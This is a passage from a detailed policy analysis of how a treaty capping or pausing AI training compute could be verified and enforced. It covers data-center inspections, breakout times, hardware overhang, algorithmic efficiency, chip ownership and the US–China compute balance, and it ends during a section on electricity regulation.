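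But as with hidden chips, the amount of computing that inspectors miss matters more than the percentage. If they could account for 99% of the computing at Colossus 2, the other 1%, running at 30% of peak speed, could still reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in about 32 hours and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months. Baker and colleagues think that sensors and taps outside the chips are best suited to rules that can tolerate fairly large errors. If so, inspectors could not rely on these devices alone to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

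### Tenants and secrets

When several tenants share a campus, it is harder to tell which of them broke a rule. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations by their customers. Inspectors could treat a provider as complicit if it failed to report a violation it should have noticed. For this to work, providers would need to know who their customers were and roughly what they were doing.

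Export controls have begun to require some of this knowledge. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires overseas data centers to get a license before supplying more than about 760 H100e of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

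Inspections also put secrets at risk. A site's location is the least sensitive of these. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Model weights, training methods and customers' data are far more sensitive. Escorts from the inspected country have long accompanied nuclear inspectors and could do the same in data centers, but they cannot help when the evidence inspectors need is itself secret.

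Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. Inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the owner would control what information left the building. The cluster could re-run samples of the declared work, as in Shavit's scheme, and send out only a short result, such as pass or fail. Fixed tests would reveal the least about the owner's work, but human auditors could follow up on unexpected results. AI auditors might be able to follow up while still revealing little, since the parties could erase the AI's memory afterward. Scher and Thiergart call the computing facilities needed for this "a tall order".

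Classified military work is probably the hardest to check, because a government might refuse to let anyone re-run it, even on a trusted cluster. The government could put that work in separate buildings and declare only the number of chips, but inspectors would then have to treat those chips as unverified. An agreement could allow this only if the unverified chips were too few to complete a forbidden training run in a reasonable time.

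### Refitting finished sites

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway exists only as a design, so the large sites running in late 2026 must have opened without it. The sites' owners have their own cameras and power meters, but inspectors would want to test or replace them before trusting the readings.

More precise measurements require more equipment. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor or tap per chip would mean making and installing millions of devices worldwide. Colossus 2 alone would need at least 440,000. If its processors are in standard racks of 72, one device per rack would reduce that to about 6,100, though the measurements would have larger errors. A meter on the main power supply would be easier still. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks its work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years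 and then add it to existing chips.

Sites still under construction offer a better opportunity. International nuclear inspectors visit some facilities as they are built to check the plans and look for hidden rooms. Governments could do the same at campuses due to open in 2027 and 2028, and ask builders to leave room for monitoring equipment.

Money for developing the equipment has been scarce. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. These total at most $14.1 million, about 0.05% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

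## What a cap or pause means once the chips are installed

A few years ago, a developer that wanted to exceed a limit on training would first have had to buy more chips, and others might have noticed. The owners of the largest sites now have the chips already. Their breakout time, meaning how long they would need to complete a forbidden run after dropping their restraint, depends on how fast those chips can work:

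Breakout time = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, the 1,475,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 would supply about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The site would pass 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in under half an hour:

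10^24 ÷ (5.9 × 10^20) ≈ 1,700 seconds ≈ 28 minutes

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times the size of a typical recent frontier run, would take about ten days. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of chips.

| Chips working on one run | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites | 5 years | 2,500 years |
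| 50,000 H100e, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order | 14 hours | 9.5 months |
| Colossus 2 | 28 minutes | 10 days |
| The five largest sites together | 9 minutes | 3 days |

Assumptions about number format and utilization matter most for small clusters. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, so they calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP rather than five. For Colossus 2, the same assumptions would only cut the time from 28 minutes to 11.

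A breakout would take longer than the final training run. In 2024, final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. If a developer had to do all the supporting work after abandoning a cap or pause, a breakout with a ten-day final run at Colossus 2 would take more than three months. But the developer could do much of that work beforehand, in experiments small enough to be legal.

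### Constant monitoring or fewer working chips

Occasional inspections work for violations that take months to prepare. If inspectors visited Colossus 2 once a month, however, its owner could finish three training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP between visits. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to register their chip clusters, which is long enough for a dozen such runs. A cap on training runs therefore needs continuous monitoring and someone with the authority to act on an alarm immediately.

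Even continuous monitoring may be too slow to enforce a low limit. The power-meter method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated needed up to a day of readings to catch most concealed training. In a day, Colossus 2 could perform enough computation to reach 10^24 FLOP about 50 times over, or perhaps 13 to 25 times if concealment slowed it as much as in their tests. In the same day, it would complete less than a tenth of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the method suits a limit near today's frontier much better than MIRI's lower one.

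If owners keep adding chips during a pause, secret development takes less time the longer the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret development to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because compute doubles every six months in the model. Both times run to months because the model covers a country's whole research effort and assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

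As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the exact months mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. An agreement that also stopped the growth in compute would keep the response time from shrinking in this way.

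The alternative is to take chips out of use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes a verified shutdown as a last resort for governments that do not trust the monitoring. A shutdown would also end the income from running existing models on those chips.

Switching off some of the chips would achieve little. If Colossus 2 lost half of its chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 20 days instead of 10. The owner would have to switch off about 95% of them to stretch the run to six months. To make the same run take a year, an entire country would have to be limited to about 40,000 working H100e, roughly half of what Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's Horinger site alone. Governments that want to keep today's AI services therefore have to accept a short breakout time and rely on monitoring.

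An owner could also switch the chips back on, so inspectors would have to stay for as long as the chips existed. Under MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the coalition certifies its destruction.

### Caps on runs, sites, stocks and power

The four kinds of cap in the table would affect customers and researchers quite differently.

| Cap on | Inference | Research | Breakout time | Main way around it |
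|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | No direct effect | Stops the largest runs but allows most experiments | Unchanged, because the chips stay in place | Many smaller runs |
| Chips per site | Little effect, because operators can serve customers from many sites | Large runs have to span several sites | Longer for one site, but not for an owner that links several | Fast connections between sites |
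| Total stock of an owner or country | Competes with research for chips | Competes with inference for chips | Longer only if the cap is below the existing stock | Hidden chips and more efficient software |
| Power per site | Competes with research for electricity | Competes with inference for electricity | Longer at first if the cap forces cuts, then shorter as chips improve | More efficient chips |

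A cap on training runs does the least harm to existing services, but it needs a careful definition of a run, because a developer could take a model from before the agreement and train it further. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Their draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models, which Colossus 2 could reach in about three minutes.

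A cap on chips per site would mostly change where the industry puts its chips. Under a limit of 100,000 H100e, the chips at Colossus 2 would have to be split among 15 sites. One such site alone would take almost five months to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the owner linked all 15 with fast optical fiber, the run would still take little more than ten days, and inspectors would have 15 sites to watch instead of one.

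A cap on the total stock of chips forces owners to trade off serving customers against doing research. That trade-off gets easier each year because developers keep finding ways to run models with less compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. If demand and service quality stayed the same, inference would need a sixth of the company's compute after a year, leaving five sixths for research. Demand would probably grow, but the amount of research could still increase under the cap.

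AI systems that do research could also speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models this with the numbers of chips and human researchers held constant. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more kinds of research tasks quickly enough and the research output of each chip rises quickly enough. Both happened in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute that developers need for training and experiments. A strict cap on runs would make that compute scarcer, so 49% is probably too high under such a cap.

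If chips kept becoming 40% more efficient each year, a fixed cap on power would allow more than five times as much compute after five years.

None of these caps would necessarily slow the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looks at how many past techniques researchers could still have discovered under limits on total operations or on hardware. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically, partly because researchers could use their compute more efficiently or run their hardware for longer. Caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025 might slow the research, and MIRI's limit is about that low.

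### Capacity left over at the end of a pause

A common objection to a pause is that it would only postpone progress and then make it more sudden. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities grow extremely fast or jump. Gradual progress would have given people more time to find problems in each generation of models before the next arrived.

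This unused potential is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much developers could increase their training compute if they wanted to and regulators let them. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued through a two-year pause, developers would have about 11 times as much compute at the end as at the start.

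The buildout has created an overhang that would remain even if chip sales stopped on the first day of a pause. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP might own a site that could do 500 times as much in ten days. Customers might use some of the chips freed from training, and the developer would then have to take those chips back to start a large run, which might slow the jump in training compute somewhat.

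The jump depends on governments lifting every limit at once. They could instead raise the training threshold in steps. If it started at 10^24 FLOP and doubled every six months, the threshold would take four and a half years to reach 5 × 10^26, however many chips developers had. But inspectors would have to keep watching throughout, and developers could still break the limit within days.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the overhang could make a pause hard to end. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the expected jump, so a society might keep extending it or lift it only very slowly. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the next models would be safe and useful, but it matters less to MIRI, which wants a halt that could last for decades.

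Governments could also keep the overhang from growing. MIRI's draft would let its executive council limit annual chip production to replacements for aging chips and a modest expansion. Banning replacements too would slowly shrink the stock. If a tenth of the remaining chips at Colossus 2 failed each year, the site would still have 59% of its chips after five years and could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. Retiring working chips would be faster but would cost their owners much more.

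Developers could put the extra compute to better use than racing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer normally spends half its compute on capabilities research. If compute doubles every six months and the developer starts a year late, it can follow the same development path with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety research or customers. In one scenario, doing only safety research for a period and then following this delayed path cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those figures depend on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The plan also needs a rule that stops the developer from using the spare compute to go faster.

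There is little direct evidence about how large the jump would be. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples. Few governments have halted a technology while its main input kept getting cheaper, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against a jump.

Evidence from AI gives more reason for concern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models and found that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. A developer that came out of a pause with ten times the compute could therefore probably gain a lot of capability from its first large training run.

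### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

How long a fixed threshold keeps out a particular capability depends on how quickly better algorithms and training data reduce the compute it needs:

Years = log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(annual improvement factor)

Most of the newer estimates of this improvement are higher than the factor of three a year underlying MIRI's draft, but they vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and compared their training compute. They found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold per year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

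MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different levels are averaged. Mertens and colleagues found a slower rate for advances shared across the industry, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

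The table shows how long each rate would take to bring a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^24.

| Estimate | Annual improvement | Time to fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared advances only | 3.5× | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 13–20 months |

Progress might be slower under a cap than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes in model design, which help more as training runs get larger. Developers who could no longer scale up their runs would miss some of those gains. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's experiments imply an improvement of only 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, though this extrapolates from far smaller runs.

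Better data could keep efficiency improving even if training runs stayed small. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If a pause left existing models in service, developers would still have plenty of models to imitate.

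More efficient training also shortens breakout time. If algorithms improved sixfold a year during a two-year pause, Colossus 2 could, with no new chips, match the result of today's ten-day run in about six and a half hours.

Regulators could lower their thresholds to keep up. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, and the change would expire after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. At a tenfold annual improvement, the limit of 16 H100e would drop below two after one year and to about a sixth of one chip after two, which could bring gaming computers under the rule. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

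## How many owners, developers and states an agreement must bind

The number of parties that must accept a cap depends on what it covers. A limit on new chips might need the cooperation of only a few manufacturers. A limit on training runs would have to bind the companies that train models, including those that rent all their chips, and probably the governments of the countries where the chips are.

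### The parties at each layer

The supply chain is narrowest where the chips are made. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The fast memory inside them comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, as MIRI notes in a post about countries that stay outside its proposed treaty. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI.

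| Layer | Main parties | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Almost every leading AI chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the market |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Over 60% for Nvidia, much of the rest for the other two |
| Chip ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Probably under half of compute in use at the end of 2025 |
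| Host states | United States, China | 72% and about 10% of compute since 2022 |

An agreement with the chip manufacturers would bind the fewest parties, but it would not affect the chips they have already sold. A government has to deal with the owners of those chips.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google has the most, with around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPU chips make up almost 4 million of that, with a confidence interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

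The 71% is uncertain because few companies say how many chips they buy. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's sales to each hyperscaler from Nvidia's comments to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It leaves out smuggled chips and counts most others when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. When a data center has several owners, Epoch AI informally assigns it to the company that seems to control the compute.

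The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia said its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that its other customers had led the growth. Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPUs, also plans to sell them to customers outside Google, such as Anthropic, which would make Anthropic a large owner of AI chips for the first time.

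The other 29% came to about 5.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, Chinese companies and newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave hold some of it, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown. An agreement that bound five owners would cover 71% of the world's AI compute, but we don't know how many it would have to bind to cover 95%.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a list of owners leaves out two of the most important developers. Epoch AI separately estimated the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column lists the main owners of that compute.

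| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

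OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an error. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI development and other uses. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a lot of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but this depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and they used 51%.

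Microsoft and other cloud companies use their own chips to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The table probably excludes this compute, which would add roughly 25% to each developer's total. A rule would need to specify whether those chips count toward the limit of the company that trained the model or the company that runs it.

The developers' share of compute is probably growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have around 80% within five years. An agreement between developers would then cover far more of the world's compute than it would now.

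### When a rival is the landlord

By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of all the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier and about half of what SpaceXAI was using. The rented chips still count as SpaceXAI's in the ownership figures but as Anthropic's in the figures for use.

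If an agreement required every owner to switch off half of its chips, SpaceXAI could meet most of its obligation by closing the site that its competitor rents, subject to the terms of the lease. A cap on each developer's use would prevent this, but SpaceXAI could then rent out any chips it wasn't allowed to use, and total compute might not fall. An agreement probably has to cover both owners and users, and keep track of which chips are counted under both an owner and a user.

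AI developers often rent chips from each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and rents from SpaceX. If each of the five developers is counted together with its parent company, at least five of the ten possible pairs have a rental contract. The companies therefore have experience making large, enforceable deals with each other, and some would lose rental income if a rival had to slow down.

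### Does a small number make agreement easier?

Parties to an agreement worry about whether the others are cheating, and the number of such relationships grows faster than the number of parties:

Pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Adding a sixth company to a group of five creates five more pairs of companies. The table compares several possible agreements by the number of pairs and by how much compute they would leave out.

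| Agreement between | Parties | Pairs | AI compute outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five hyperscalers | 5 | 10 | 29% of the stock at the end of 2025 |
| The five developers | 5 | 10 | Probably more than half of compute in use at the end of 2025 |
| All of these companies | 8 | 28 | About 26% of the stock at the end of 2025 |
| The United States and China | 2 | 1 | About 18% of compute since 2022 |
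| All host countries | 32 | 496 | Mainly hidden chips |

The last row uses a figure from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which cites research finding that 32 countries host data centers suitable for advanced AI development. The third row has eight companies because Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and developers. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to the hyperscalers nearly triples the number of pairs but brings in only about 3% more of the world's chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own so few. Their signatures would still matter because they decide what to train.

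The formula exaggerates the difficulty of larger agreements if one body does the checking. Thirty-two countries that all accept the same inspectors have 32 relationships to manage instead of 496. The formula also ignores that a company in a small group has more power to block a deal. If one of a hundred equal owners refuses to sign, the others can go ahead and lose only 1% of the coverage, but an agreement without Google would leave out about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

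Even 1% of the world's stock, about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, would be enough for a frontier training run, whether those chips were hidden or just not covered by the agreement. So none of the company agreements in the table would be enough for a halt. They would be more useful for slowing the largest developers, provided those developers were willing to let smaller competitors catch up.

### Why companies can't settle it among themselves

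On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). This is evidence that a handful of rivals can agree in principle quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that efforts to prevent the risks need time to catch up with the models' capabilities. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed a few days later that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown publicly until it has to delay a product that a competitor is about to release.

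American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to limit output or hold back products could violate it. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. AI companies can still slow down individually. Congress could also give them an exemption, or impose the same limit on all of them, since a limit set by law would not be an agreement between competitors. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps.

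A fixed list of companies would also go out of date. Nvidia's newer customers are buying more chips, and a developer doesn't have to be among the five largest to train a good model. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), thanks to pruning and careful selection of its data. Parameter counts are only a loose guide to training compute, and a few benchmarks don't cover everything Grok 4 can do. Still, if a developer that publishes its weights doesn't sign, other signatures can't easily make up for it, because once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't withdraw it or control what they train it to do next.

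Governments can solve some of these problems, because a law can cover companies that don't exist yet. But governments also have their own interests, so a company that favors slowing down can't promise that its government will do the same, or that the army won't start a project with other chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reports that Anthropic and its allies in Washington argue the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Their support for limiting the pace of development is therefore partly an argument for tighter export controls.

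### The United States and China

An American law would reach more of the world's AI compute than any company agreement. The American share of new compute has been 72% since 2022 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The five hyperscalers are all American, so the US government also has some power over the chips they own in other countries.

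Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to 15% because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Its estimate of about 10%, based on customs data, covers all the compute that ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. An older count of known clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025, when Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

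Smuggling could explain most of the gap between 5% and 10%. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the roughly one million that Chinese companies bought legally gives China about 8% of the world total.

The true number may be higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If these were as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2, they would amount to about 1.8 million H100e, just above the top of Epoch AI's range, though that range stops a year earlier. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Some of those servers contain no AI chips, and their firm keeps its more detailed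 evidence private. Under a treaty, China would have to admit to having smuggled chips before inspectors could count them.

China's own chips add relatively little compute for their number. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is roughly half as fast as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. But Chinese buyers are becoming less dependent on Nvidia. According to IDC figures cited in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000.

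How far China falls behind depends partly on American policy. Rhodium Group compared US compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two policies. One would let Chinese companies rent chips through American hyperscalers. The other would strictly enforce controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | In 2030, if it grows slowly |
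|---|---|---|---|
| Allow renting through US companies | 7× | 3× | 5× |
| Strict controls | 12× | 5× | 17× |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between these policies. Even under the strict version, an agreement would still need China. If the United States has 72% of the roughly 45 million H100e now running, a rival with a twelfth of the American total would still have 2.7 million, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2. A large lead may make the United States more comfortable with a modest slowdown, but an American halt would not stop development in other countries.

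### Other host countries

The 18% of compute that has gone to neither country would come to about 8 million H100e at present. It is spread very unevenly among the other 30 host countries. Equal shares would be about 270,000 each, more than the 200,000 in the earlier example. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at less than 5%. All of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centers together appear to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported major AI clusters.

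The Gulf could become more important. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. In their financial model of a 100-megawatt site, a one-year delay costs more than $500 million, more than doubling the electricity price would. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth place in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A country that stayed out of an agreement could attract builders who wanted to avoid delays elsewhere. War has made the Gulf less attractive for now. An 18-month delay would drop the Emirates to fourth place in the model, and Epoch AI warned in April that the conflict with Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

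Southeast Asian countries matter to an agreement because AI hardware passes through them. Malaysia, for example, could weaken an agreement without having a frontier developer of its own. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the smuggling allegations, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That would buy roughly 150,000 H100e at about $31,000 each. *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, by Seer and Tseng, describes Malaysia as a critical point in this trade and suggests ways to draw the region closer to the United States.

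In November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist and required licenses for exports to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. But a data center's location doesn't determine who controls its compute. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American inspectors working under an agreement might therefore find a foreign developer's training run in Texas.

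### A coalition without everyone

MIRI argues that a halt could work even if many countries refused to join. The plan relies on the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and their partners, which together make the chips, memory and lithography machines an outsider would need. If they stopped supplying outsiders, no other country could produce modern AI chips for a long time. Members would also monitor their own data centers so that outsiders couldn't get around the ban by renting chips there. The chips already in other countries would gradually wear out.

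Members would also restrict people and companies. They would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help with banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it could face arrest. Members would help poorer countries with the cost of monitoring and could ban AI services from countries that refused to join. If an outsider kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

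This is a fairly convincing answer to the claim that every country has to sign, because most countries have few AI chips and no way to make more. It helps much less with the largest states, because MIRI considers it vital to include every country with very large numbers of advanced chips. The coalition can leave out some countries and still cover nearly all compute, but it can't start until the United States and China agree.

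Leaving China out would also cause trouble in the supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths they need. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor shock as the United States, so China would probably suffer more from a complete break, though each could hurt the other.

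Phillips-Robins and colleagues also propose a coalition of democracies that would pool their energy, capital and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian states. It would be easier to assemble than MIRI's because the members are already allies, and it could agree on common rules for reporting incidents. But its purpose is to win a competition with China, so it would have trouble persuading China that the same export controls were part of a plan for everyone to stop.

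MIRI lists several other problems with leaving countries outside an agreement. Cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. Small countries might let others pay for the monitoring, and companies inside the coalition would lobby to leave if foreign competitors undercut them. A few researchers who moved abroad could greatly help a project outside the coalition. MIRI argues that rewards and penalties would bring most countries in over time, as they did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and MIRI believes a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

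Withdrawal by a country with many chips would be especially dangerous. The draft gives a departing member 12 months to help disable its large clusters, which is far longer than a breakout would take. The coalition would have to act at the first sign of cheating, possibly against a nuclear power.

Cutting off new chips also works slowly. If an outsider lost a tenth of its chips every year but tripled the efficiency of its algorithms every year, after five years it could do the equivalent of more than 140 times as much training as at the start. MIRI expects algorithms to improve much more slowly in a country with little compute and few experts, and thinks such a country would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is plausible for a country with a few thousand chips, but one with several hundred thousand could already train a frontier model, so the coalition would have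 to disable its chips or persuade it to join.

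## Electricity supply and utility regulation as a limit on compute

Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a federal laboratory projects 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The seven Stargate sites alone would need about as much power as New York City at its peak. Chips can't run without electricity, so utilities and their regulators already affect how fast compute grows. But they act under laws about reliability and cost, which would make it hard to enforce a compute cap through the grid.

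### From request to power

A company that wants a gigawatt from the grid first applies to the local utility. In many regions, a grid operator also balances supply and demand across several utilities and plans the larger lines. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, Indiana and Virginia. State commissions regulate what utilities charge their customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission and wholesale trade between states.

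| Step | What happens | Who can delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Utility study | Engineers model the new load and list the upgrades it needs | The utility |
| Connection queue | The grid operator checks the effect on the wider network, sometimes for a batch of projects at once | The grid operator, under rules from FERC or, in Texas, the state |
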